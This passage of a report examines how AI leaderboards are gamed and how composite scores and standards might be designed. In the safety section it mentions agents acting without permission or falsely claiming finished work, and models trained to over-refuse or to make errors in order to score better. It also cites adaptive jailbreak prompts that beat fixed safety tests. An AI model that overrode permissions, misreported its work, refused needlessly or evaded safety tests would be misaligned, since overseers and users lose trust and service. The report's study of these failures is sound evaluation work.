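Raman and colleagues explain this with a game in which developers divide their effort among several skills to win as many comparisons as possible. In one example, coding and writing count equally, and each of two developers gets four times as much out of effort on its own specialty. In equilibrium, each works only on its specialty. A little more effort there would raise its win rate at a rate of 5.6 percentage points per unit, just enough to be worthwhile, while effort on the other skill would add only 2.8.

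If the leaderboard's makers raised the weight of coding to 80%, the writing specialist would, by the same formula, gain 4.4 points per unit of improvement in coding and only 2.2 per unit in writing. Raising a skill's weight therefore gives developers who care about their place in the index more reason to work on that skill.

Such subsidies can go to the wrong skills. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market with 13 benchmarks that give reasoning and coding more weight than consumers' needs justify. They give communication too little weight early on and safety too little later. Developers who follow the scores therefore invest in a different mix of skills from the one consumers need. This mismatch is an assumption of the simulation, which copies the benchmarks of 2023, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure its size today. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that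 companies have an incentive to influence benchmark design in favor of their own strengths, and that this incentive grows as more money depends on the scores.

### The case for competing on the same tests

Leaderboards can steer research in useful directions, as the ImageNet competition did when it sped up the adoption of deep learning. Critics argue that fixed tests narrow research, reward gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. Hardt (2025) sets out their case at length in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, but he is one of the best-known defenders of benchmarks, and his main argument is about rankings.

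*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible, with noisy data from the web. Researchers trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed the same. If this holds generally, a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are a poor measure of how good each model is. Years of competition on ImageNet would then have selected methods that really were better.

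Hardt's defense is strong for ImageNet but carries over to language models only in part. In the ImageNot experiment, every model was trained on the same data. Language model benchmarks usually include only test items, and developers choose their own training data, so one model may have had more training relevant to the test than another. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they are meant to measure similar skills. The rankings agree better after every model receives the same benchmark-specific training. Hardt's defense therefore works best when models are equally prepared, and they aren't on most public leaderboards.

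### What people mean by gaming

People use "gaming" for several practices that call for different remedies. On a benchmark of math word problems, they would look like this:

| Practice | What the developer does | What happens on a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test items | Trains the model on the benchmark's own problems and answers | The score drops on new problems of the same kind |
| Training for the task | Trains it on thousands of similar problems in the same answer format | The score holds on similar problems, but may not carry over to other mathematics |
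| Selective submission | Tests 20 versions and publishes only the best result | The part of the lead that was luck disappears |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues named the second practice "training on the test task". It need not be cheating, since a tutoring company would be happy with a model that had practiced word problems. But it misleads readers when only some of the models have practiced and readers take the difference in scores for a difference in general ability. It is also hard to police, because the benchmark's items never appear in the training data and the rules often don't forbid it.

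### Benchmark design as a game

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, ask whether developers would ever stop training for the task. In their game, the designer of a benchmark first announces how the test will work. The developers, who know how good every model really is, then decide how much extra training to pay for:

payoff = reward for the final rank − cost of the extra training

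An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer would want to change only its own. Chen and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, no developer does extra training and the ranking is correct. But an equilibrium exists only if, for every pair of neighbors in the ranking, overtaking costs at least as much as the higher place is worth.

Suppose model A is better than model B, first place is worth 10 more than second, and training B enough to overtake A would cost 3. If neither developer trains further, B's developer will spend the 3 to take the lead. A's developer then pays to retake it. Once A is so far ahead that catching up would cost more than 10, B's developer gives up. A's extra training is then unnecessary, so A's developer stops too, and the cycle can repeat.

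The race is most tempting where scores are close together, as on saturated benchmarks and on very hard ones where every model does badly. The temptation also depends on which ranks get attention. If only the top ten models get noticed, it is greatest around tenth place. Ranking models as tied when the benchmark can't separate them would remove the reward for tiny gains within a group, though such gains would still be rewarded at the group's edge.

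Chen and colleagues study the remedy behind Hardt's argument about rankings, in which the benchmark designer trains every model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. This training has diminishing returns, so once every model has had some, more of it adds very little. They tested this on WinoGrande with five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, using size as a stand-in for true quality. Without the shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, changing it would take an estimated 384,668 extra steps. That estimate comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the 3,000 steps in the experiment, so only its rough size is meaningful.

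The method costs more to run than an ordinary test, and Chen and colleagues admit that it may fail to separate what a model can do from how well it adapts. The designer also has to be able to train every model, which companies that sell access to closed models may not allow. A buyer who will use a model as sold may care more about how it performs without the extra training.

### How many tasks a developer would have to train on

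Training on the test items themselves is cruder, and in May 2026 Gordienko and colleagues worked out how much of it a developer would need to reach first place. They treat each benchmark as a voter who ranks the models. Training a model on a benchmark's items is then like what voting theorists call shift bribery, which means bribing a voter to move one candidate up the list without reordering the others.

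Finding the cheapest set of bribes is provably NP-hard under mean win rate and the Borda count, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives leaderboards little protection, because real ones are small enough for ordinary optimization software to find the exact answer.

Suppose a leaderboard ranks three hypothetical models on four tasks. R scores 80 on every task, S scores 78 on every task, and T scores 75 on three tasks and 30 on the fourth. If T's developer trains on the fourth task and raises that score to 100, T's average rises from 63.75 to 81.25 and T takes first place. Under mean win rate, the developer would have to train on three tasks to take first place, because a perfect score on one task still beats only two models and can't make up for losing to R on the other three.

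Gordienko and colleagues did this calculation for every model in two real suites. The table shows the median number of tasks a model's developer would have to train on:

| Suite | Mean win rate | Arithmetic mean | Median score | Pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models) | 22 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 44.5 | 16 | 23 | 29 |

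The calculation assumes that training on a task gives a perfect score on it, does not lower scores on other tasks, and takes the same resources for every task. It also assumes that competing models do not improve. In practice, training on leaked test data often raises scores less than this and can make a model worse at other things, so a developer would probably need to train on more tasks than calculated.

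The medians also describe typical models, and a typical model out of 4,507 has no realistic chance of first place. Rigging is a greater concern for models already near the top, whose developers are the most likely to try it. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could reach first place under the arithmetic mean by training on at most five tasks, compared with about 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority was therefore harder to rig than mean win rate for these models. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could lead under the arithmetic mean by training on at most five subjects. Only one could under mean win rate, and it must be the model already in the lead.

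Adding models can reorder a ranking built from votes, as it can with mean win rate. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), adding ten copies of a well-chosen model lifted another model from 19th place to 4th, although gains of one to seven places were more typical. Someone who can decide which models take part may therefore still be able to manipulate a ranking even if its rule resists bribery.

### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

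The best-documented dispute about selective submission concerns Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers privately tested many unreleased versions and published only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no privately tested versions from academic labs.

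Picking the best of several scores raises the reported score even if the versions are identical, because scores vary by chance (the winner's curse). Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

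They also found large differences in access to data. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every question voters send it and can train on those questions. Google and OpenAI had received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 open-weights models had received a combined 29.7%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data did little for other tasks, which makes this a good example of training for the task. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 models to voters but officially listed only 47 as retired.

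Many of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Cohere, which competes on Arena. They disclose this and say their experience submitting models prompted the study.

Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. It also pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as judge, so the gain there is weak evidence about how people would vote. This is a fair objection to the stronger versions of the claim. Arena also gave the share of open models as 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributed to the study. Most of the gap disappears if open-weights models count as open, because the study's own figures then add up to 38.6%.

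The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and one part of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, while another reports about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks as new votes come in.

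A rough calculation suggests that luck alone could raise a score by close to Arena's figure. The best of 27 equally good versions should score about two standard errors too high. The margins of error on the Aya-Vision-8B scores were around 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10 and a gain of about 20 points. The gain would be smaller with more votes per version. Twenty points is far below 100, but a 17-point difference between two identical models was enough for four other models to rank between them.

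Arena also replied that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is just noise. That is right, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can discard its unlucky scores benefits from noise.

Larger gains require versions that really differ, and Arena has a better case for allowing private testing of those. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as saying that if private testing helps developers serve "millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is true for a company building a chatbot for the general public, but such testing is less helpful to someone who uses Arena to choose a model for legal research.

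Arena's rules changed after the study. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), updated in May, introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than ten versions at once. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the operators began in July to give less weight to pairs of models that meet often, and in September they extended the label, now called "preliminary", to any model tested anonymously before release. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, compare with the study's recommendations as follows:

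| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no retractions | Not adopted. Developers can withdraw unreleased versions |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Developers can test several, as capacity allows |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models to voters where more votes are most needed | Partly. Chances are usually equal, with more for new and leading models |
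| Publish a list of retired models | Adopted |

Arena also made rules that closely fit the Llama 4 case. If a developer wants a score at launch for a model that isn't yet public, it must confirm in writing that the tested version is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. But a developer can still test many versions and release the one with the luckiest score. Arena's newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows this.

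*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) examines a different remedy, in which developers rank their own models and no model can score above one that its developer ranked higher. If Cohere had ranked the 1,052-point copy first, the other copy would also have received 1,052. Developers can still have a reason to lie. Suppose a company has a strong closed model that can't win the overall ranking and a weaker open one that might win among open models. An honest ranking could only lower the open model's score, so the company benefits from ranking the open model first. A revised version of the method ignores the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to settle the order.

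### When a safety score becomes the target

Ulurmak and Kurban describe the general danger that safety metrics can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. Apart from safetywashing, the easiest way to raise scores without showing that a model is safer is to make it refuse more. A developer could train a model on thousands of refusals and gain points on any leaderboard that doesn't also test over-refusal.

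Scoring rules can have less obvious loopholes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two in its ranking of AI agents. The "steerability" score previously measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it, so a model could earn credit only after making a mistake, and more mistakes gave it more chances. The score for recovering from failed computer commands had a similar flaw. A developer seeking only to raise these scores could have trained a model to make small errors and fix them promptly. Arena did not report that anyone had, and it changed both rules in the fall of 2026.

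Safety results now have public rankings of their own. On October 8, 2026, Arena launched an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions of agents at work. It measures failures such as acting without permission or claiming to have finished work that isn't done. Developers can't memorize these sessions in advance because users supply the tasks, but they might still find shortcuts. For example, an agent that asked for permission before every step would never act without it, but would be very annoying to use. Arena reports that alignment is improving across generations of models, but the index can't have caused this improvement because those models came out before it did.

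Gaming is also harder to notice on safety benchmarks than on capability benchmarks. A company that buys a coding model with an inflated score will find out within days, but a bank may use a model for a year before anyone tries the kind of attack for which its safety score overstated its resistance.

Ulurmak and Kurban warn against inferring the cause from symptoms alone and recommend comparing the score with an independent measurement of the same property. Leaderboard makers could do this by running a second test of each safety property and leaving its score out of the ranking. If the ranked score rises over several generations of models and the unranked one doesn't, developers are probably training for the ranked test. Chen and colleagues propose training every model on the benchmark's data before measuring capability, but this would work poorly for safety because training every model to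 refuse would change the behavior that buyers want to know about.

### Which defenses work against what

Keeping test items private is the standard way to stop developers from training on them. The protection is limited, because a leaderboard that tests a closed model usually has to send the items to the developer's servers. The leaderboard's makers therefore need the developer to agree not to keep the items or train on them. Private items also do little to stop developers from training for the task, since the subject and format are usually public.

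Regularly replacing old items with new ones limits the damage from leaks, and benchmark makers can publish the retired items so that outsiders can check them for mistakes. But Arena gets new questions every day, and practice on its old ones still seems to help models on similar questions. To counter training for the task, benchmark makers also have to change the kind of task, as Artificial Analysis has repeatedly done. That makes old and new scores harder to compare.

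Ranking models under two rules also makes training on test items less rewarding, because a developer who wants to lead under both the arithmetic mean and mean win rate has to train on at least as many tasks as the harder rule requires. For the median model on BIG-Bench Hard, that minimum is 22 tasks instead of 13.

To counter selective submission, leaderboards should wait for new votes after a model's release before publishing its score. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 new votes reduces the error to about 6.6 points. Dropping the old votes removes that error entirely, though the margin of error is wider at first. Arena doesn't specify in its policy whether the old votes stay in the score, but in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's results on four of its leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onward. The makers of a benchmark with fixed items can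 do much the same by testing the public version themselves, on items the developer hasn't seen, and counting the first complete run.

A leaderboard score doesn't show how many versions of a model the developer tried. Leaderboards could publish that number beside the score, even if they keep the failed versions' results private. Readers could then judge how much of a narrow lead may be due to luck.

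## Which standards exist and what they leave open

Arena, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI each write their own rules, and no other leaderboard has to follow them. A common standard for combining test results would have to settle at least eight things:

- the claim that the final number supports
- the rule for adding and removing tests
- whether a higher score is good or bad
- the common scale
- the weights
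- the treatment of missing results
- version numbers and the treatment of old scores
- the reporting of uncertainty

The makers of five working indices have made very different choices:

| Index | Claim | What goes in | A higher score means | Common scale | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Overall capability of current models | Nine benchmarks | More capable | Percentages, with Elo ratings converted by a fixed formula | Set by the makers, 25% per category |
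| Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability over several years | 59 benchmarks | More capable | A curve fitted to all the scores | A result of the fit |
| Center for AI Safety's Risk Index (at launch) | Risk from a model's behavior | Six safety tests | Riskier | 0 to 100 on each test | Equal |
| Concordia AI's Risk Index | Risk in each of four domains | Tests of dangerous capability and of safety | Riskier | One capability and one safety score per domain | Set by a formula that may change between versions |
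| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | How well companies manage safety | 37 indicators, only four of them benchmarks or groups of benchmarks | Safer practices | American grade points | Chosen by each expert |

If a new model knew far more biology and chemistry than its predecessor but refused the same requests, its Epoch score would probably rise, and so would its biological and chemical risk on Concordia AI's platform. Its score on the Center for AI Safety's index might not change, and all three results could be correct.

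The makers also differ on old scores, missing results and uncertainty. Epoch AI revises old scores. Artificial Analysis and Concordia AI number their versions, and the Future of Life Institute publishes dated editions. Epoch AI's formula ignores missing results once a model has enough scores, but a company that skips the Institute's survey loses credit. Epoch AI publishes margins of error, while the Institute doesn't show how much its experts disagreed.

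### Official guidance on single tests

Most official guidance is about running one test well. NIST released a draft of its voluntary practices for automated benchmarks in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with findings on the reliability of AI agents. NIST has also published statistical methods for putting a margin of error on benchmark results and illustrated them with 22 models on three benchmarks.

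The best practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft. It advises outside evaluators to grade every model's answers by the same criteria, but allows them to vary the prompts and settings to find out what each model can do at its best. It also advises them to check automatic grading against human judgments on a representative sample. The Network warns that automation can lead evaluators to favor whatever a machine can easily score.

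Much of a safety leaderboard falls outside the document's scope, which excludes refusal tests, propensity tests, tests of agents and the interpretation of results.

The Network also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means that flaws in the test don't explain the result, that the result holds outside the test, and that other people can obtain it again. These are properties of a single evaluation, so two companies could meet all three requirements with different benchmarks and still publish results that nobody can compare.

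### Standards from ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Two of the committee's standards on AI testing cite benchmarks from MLCommons, a nonprofit engineering consortium, as examples of standardized methods, but the citations don't oblige anyone to use the benchmarks.

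A more relevant standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is still in preparation. Singapore put it forward in April 2026 as the first international standard for testing generative AI systems, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). ISO/IEC says it will cover how to assess the quality, including the safety, of systems that answer text prompts with text, and how to analyze and interpret the results. So it could eventually include rules for combining results, although the published summary doesn't mention any.

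In July 2026, ISO/IEC published TR 42106, a technical report on benchmarking AI quality (ISO/IEC, 2026). Its final draft explains why a universal index would be difficult to create. Developers of medical classifiers often report F1, which assumes that a clinic can act on every prediction. A clinic with time for only ten patients needs to know whether the ten highest-ranked predictions are right. The draft calls such metrics "mutually incommensurable", meaning that they have no common unit.

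Averages can also hide the failures that matter most. The draft gives the example of a driverless car that has to recognize street signs and pedestrians. A detector that scores 95% on each of four kinds of sign and 50% on pedestrians averages 86%. Another that scores 80% on all five categories averages 80%, but most people would prefer it because it recognizes pedestrians more reliably.

The draft proposes stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. A simple program that estimates people's income to choose advertisements would face lighter requirements than a neural network that helps a bank decide on home loans. This supports separate benchmark suites for different uses and gives little support to a single index for everybody.

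### Official work on combining results

NIST has come closer to a method for combining results in ARIA, a program for testing AI under varied real-world conditions. According to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA merges expert annotations with feedback from human testers in a tree structure, which lets evaluators examine specific parts of the result. NIST's report on the pilot leaves several of the hardest decisions to future work. NIST intends to explore weights for the indicators, carry uncertainty through the tree, and formalize the underlying mathematics.

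*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft NIST released in August 2026, describes a method for building an assessment out of several tests. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Each organization designs the assessment around its own goals. This should suit a hospital or a bank, but two organizations that follow the method will probably choose different tests, so their totals won't be comparable.

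*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes templates that NIST plans to submit as the basis for an ISO/IEC standard. The basic template for models requires only enough information to identify the model. A fuller default version recommends benchmark results but leaves margins of error and breakdowns of performance optional. A developer could therefore conform to either version without publishing any benchmark scores.

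The templates also define a model as its architecture and trained parameters, excluding the filters that often run alongside it. A commercial chatbot's refusal score may depend on both the model and the filters, so testers would need to document which configuration they used.

Profiles may be the most useful part for leaderboards. A profile is a stricter version of the standard that makes optional fields compulsory, and anyone can write one. A leaderboard's makers could use one to require margins of error from every developer they list.

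### How AILuminate turns answers into a grade

AILuminate is the most developed industry example of a combined safety grade. As *AILuminate* (2025) explains, MLCommons sends a system single prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime and child exploitation. Several automatic evaluators then label each response as violating the benchmark's safety rules or not. The main score is the percentage of violating responses, which MLCommons compares with a reference:

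ratio = system's percentage / reference percentage

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of responses violate the rules |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference at the second-best score among systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. This guarantees that at least two such systems get Good or better.

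If the reference is 2%, a system with 0.9% violating responses has a ratio of 0.45 and gets Very Good. If better small models later lower the reference to 0.8%, the same system has a ratio of about 1.13 and drops to Good, although its behavior hasn't changed. MLCommons expects the reference to improve and so raise the standard over time, but this makes a grade hard to interpret without its date. At a reference of 0.2% or lower, Very Good would disappear, because any system with half the reference's violations would already be Excellent.

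The overall grade pools responses from all the hazards. Suppose each of the twelve categories has the same number of prompts and the reference violation rate is 2% in each. A system with a violation rate of 1% in eleven categories and 13% in violent crime would average 2% and get Good overall, but Poor for violent crime. MLCommons' separate grades for each hazard are therefore important. They are imperfect too, because MLCommons counts a harmful response under the hazard of the prompt, even if the response is dangerous in some other way.

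MLCommons considers errors by the automatic evaluators the largest source of uncertainty it has observed. It tuned them to miss few violations, so they wrongly flag many acceptable responses. The same bias affects the reference, and MLCommons argues that this substantially reduces the effect on grades, but it doesn't remove it. If a system violates the rules in 1% of responses and the reference in 2%, the true ratio is 0.5. If the evaluators also flag 3% of acceptable responses, the measured percentages are about 4% and 5%, and the ratio becomes 0.8. The system then gets Good instead of the Very Good it deserves. MLCommons acknowledges that the margin of error can span several grades.

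It also keeps secret how it combines the evaluators' labels, so that developers can't exploit the method to get a perfect score. Outsiders therefore can't fully reproduce a grade, which makes AILuminate harder to audit.

### Which safety results developers publish

A shared formula would be of little use without results to put into it. Stanford HAI looked at which benchmark results developers had reported for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results on nine capability benchmarks, but only five of 63 on nine benchmarks of safety and responsible behavior. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with more than two safety results, and GPT-5.2 was the only one with a score on StrongREJECT.

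The five results also measure different kinds of things, since the nine benchmarks range from social bias to hacking ability. No rule for combining scores could rank seven models from these results.

Stanford HAI cautions that the gaps don't show neglect, because companies also run internal tests and hire or train people to attack their models. But companies rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks. Standardizing is difficult partly because a fairness measure that works for a hiring tool may not suit medical diagnosis. This is a weaker reason not to standardize jailbreak tests, which apply more uniformly. Disclosure in general has also declined. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they reveal, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

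Independent testers can fill many of the gaps without waiting for developers. Stanford HAI found that the main public evaluators focused on capability, although Artificial Analysis and Arena now have safety rankings.

### An older standard for country rankings

Economists and statisticians faced similar problems when they combined figures on health, income or education into rankings of countries. A standard reference is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, wrote it with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to improve the techniques behind such rankings. Mazziotta (2024), of the Italian Institute of Statistics, lists ten steps for building a composite index. Most of them work for leaderboards, but some need changes:

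| Step | Use on a leaderboard |
|---|---|
| Theoretical framework | Works: state what the index measures and for whom |
| Data selection | Needs added checks for leaked and saturated tests |
| Imputation of missing data | Risky, because developers choose what to publish |
| Multivariate analysis | Works: find tests that duplicate each other or only track capability |
| Normalization | Needs a scale that new models don't change |
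| Weighting and aggregation | Works as a step, but has no single correct answer |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis | Works, with repeated runs and different graders added |
| Back to the data | Works: show the separate scores behind the total |
| Links to other indicators | Works: compare the index with outside measures |
| Visualization | Works, if models that the tests can't separate share a place |

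Imputation, which means estimating a missing score, is the step most likely to go wrong. Using the average of a model's other scores rewards developers for hiding bad results, just as averaging only the available scores does. Even an estimate that accounts for each test's difficulty can't reveal a weakness that only the missing test would have shown.

Normalization is harder for leaderboards than for country indices because new models keep arriving and can shift the scale, while the list of countries barely changes. AI standards would also need rules about training for the test, since models can raise their scores by memorizing answers, a problem that country indicators such as life expectancy don't have.

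Sensitivity analysis is probably the most valuable step to borrow, and it takes little work. It means repeating the calculation with other reasonable choices and reporting how the ranking changes. Of the seven rules for combining the coding, biology, chemistry and law scores of three imaginary models, only two put model A first. A leaderboard could print "first under two of seven rules" beside A's name.

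### The case for and against a common standard

Supporters of a standard argue that it would let people in different countries and professions compare systems in the same terms. MLCommons adds that standards based on open benchmarks would let a startup use the same tests as a large company without paying license fees. MLCommons makes some of those benchmarks and so has an interest in their adoption, but the argument doesn't depend on whose benchmarks the standard uses. A standard would also make audits easier. If leaderboards had to publish their formulas and results in a common form, an outsider could recalculate a ranking and check whether a new leader came from a better model or a change of weights.

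The strongest reason for caution is that safety tests are still immature. AILuminate's predecessor, version 0.5, came out in 2024 and followed many of the best practices of the time, but McGregor and colleagues recount that its makers found problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on the next version, whereas a law that required version 0.5 would have kept its faults in use.

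Even the newer version relies on fixed prompts. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adapted its jailbreak prompts to the system under attack, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A good grade on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that a system would resist an attacker who adapts prompts this way.

Standards also take time to publish. The final draft of ISO/IEC's technical report went to a vote in December 2025, and the report came out seven months later. In those seven months, Artificial Analysis released two new versions of its index, and it has replaced several more benchmarks since. A fixed suite of benchmarks would give every developer the same target to train for, and it would soon stop distinguishing between models. This has nearly happened with HELM Safety, where Stanford HAI found that most models from 2024 and 2025 score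 between 0.90 and 0.98.

Most of these objections apply to a standard that fixes the tests and weights. They are much weaker against one that fixes what leaderboards must disclose, because leaderboard makers could still replace a bad test immediately. Two leaderboards could follow a disclosure standard and rank the same models in opposite orders, but readers could find out why. Secrecy is a harder problem, because publishing private questions or grading methods would help developers train for them. An independent auditor would have to check those parts.

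### A disclosure checklist

MLCommons already has a small disclosure rule for AILuminate. According to MLCommons, anyone who states a system's overall grade must include the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system, and the date on which they retrieved the result. A leaderboard that combines several tests should disclose more, but the information could still fit on one page:

| Subject | What to disclose |
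|---|---|
| Claim | What the index measures, who should use it, and what it leaves out |
| Models | Exact version, effort setting, and whether filters were active |
| Tests | Name, version, language and number of items for each |
| Changes to the suite | The rule for adding or dropping tests, and the reason for each change |
| Direction | What a higher score means on each test and on the index |
| Simple baselines | Scores for guessing, refusing everything and answering everything |
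| Scale | The full formula, and whether adding a model changes other models' scores |
| Weights | Stated and effective weights, with the correlations between tests |
| Minimum scores | Any result that excludes a model whatever its total |
| Grading | The grader, its instructions, and its error rate against human judgments |
| Missing results | Which are missing, how the index treats them, and who supplied the others |
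| Old scores | Whether they change, and how to get earlier versions |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error, range of plausible ranks, and rank under other reasonable methods |
| Private testing | How many versions of a model the developer tried before release |
| Interests | Funding, and any ties to the developers on the leaderboard |
| Secret parts | What the makers withhold, why, and which outsider has checked it |
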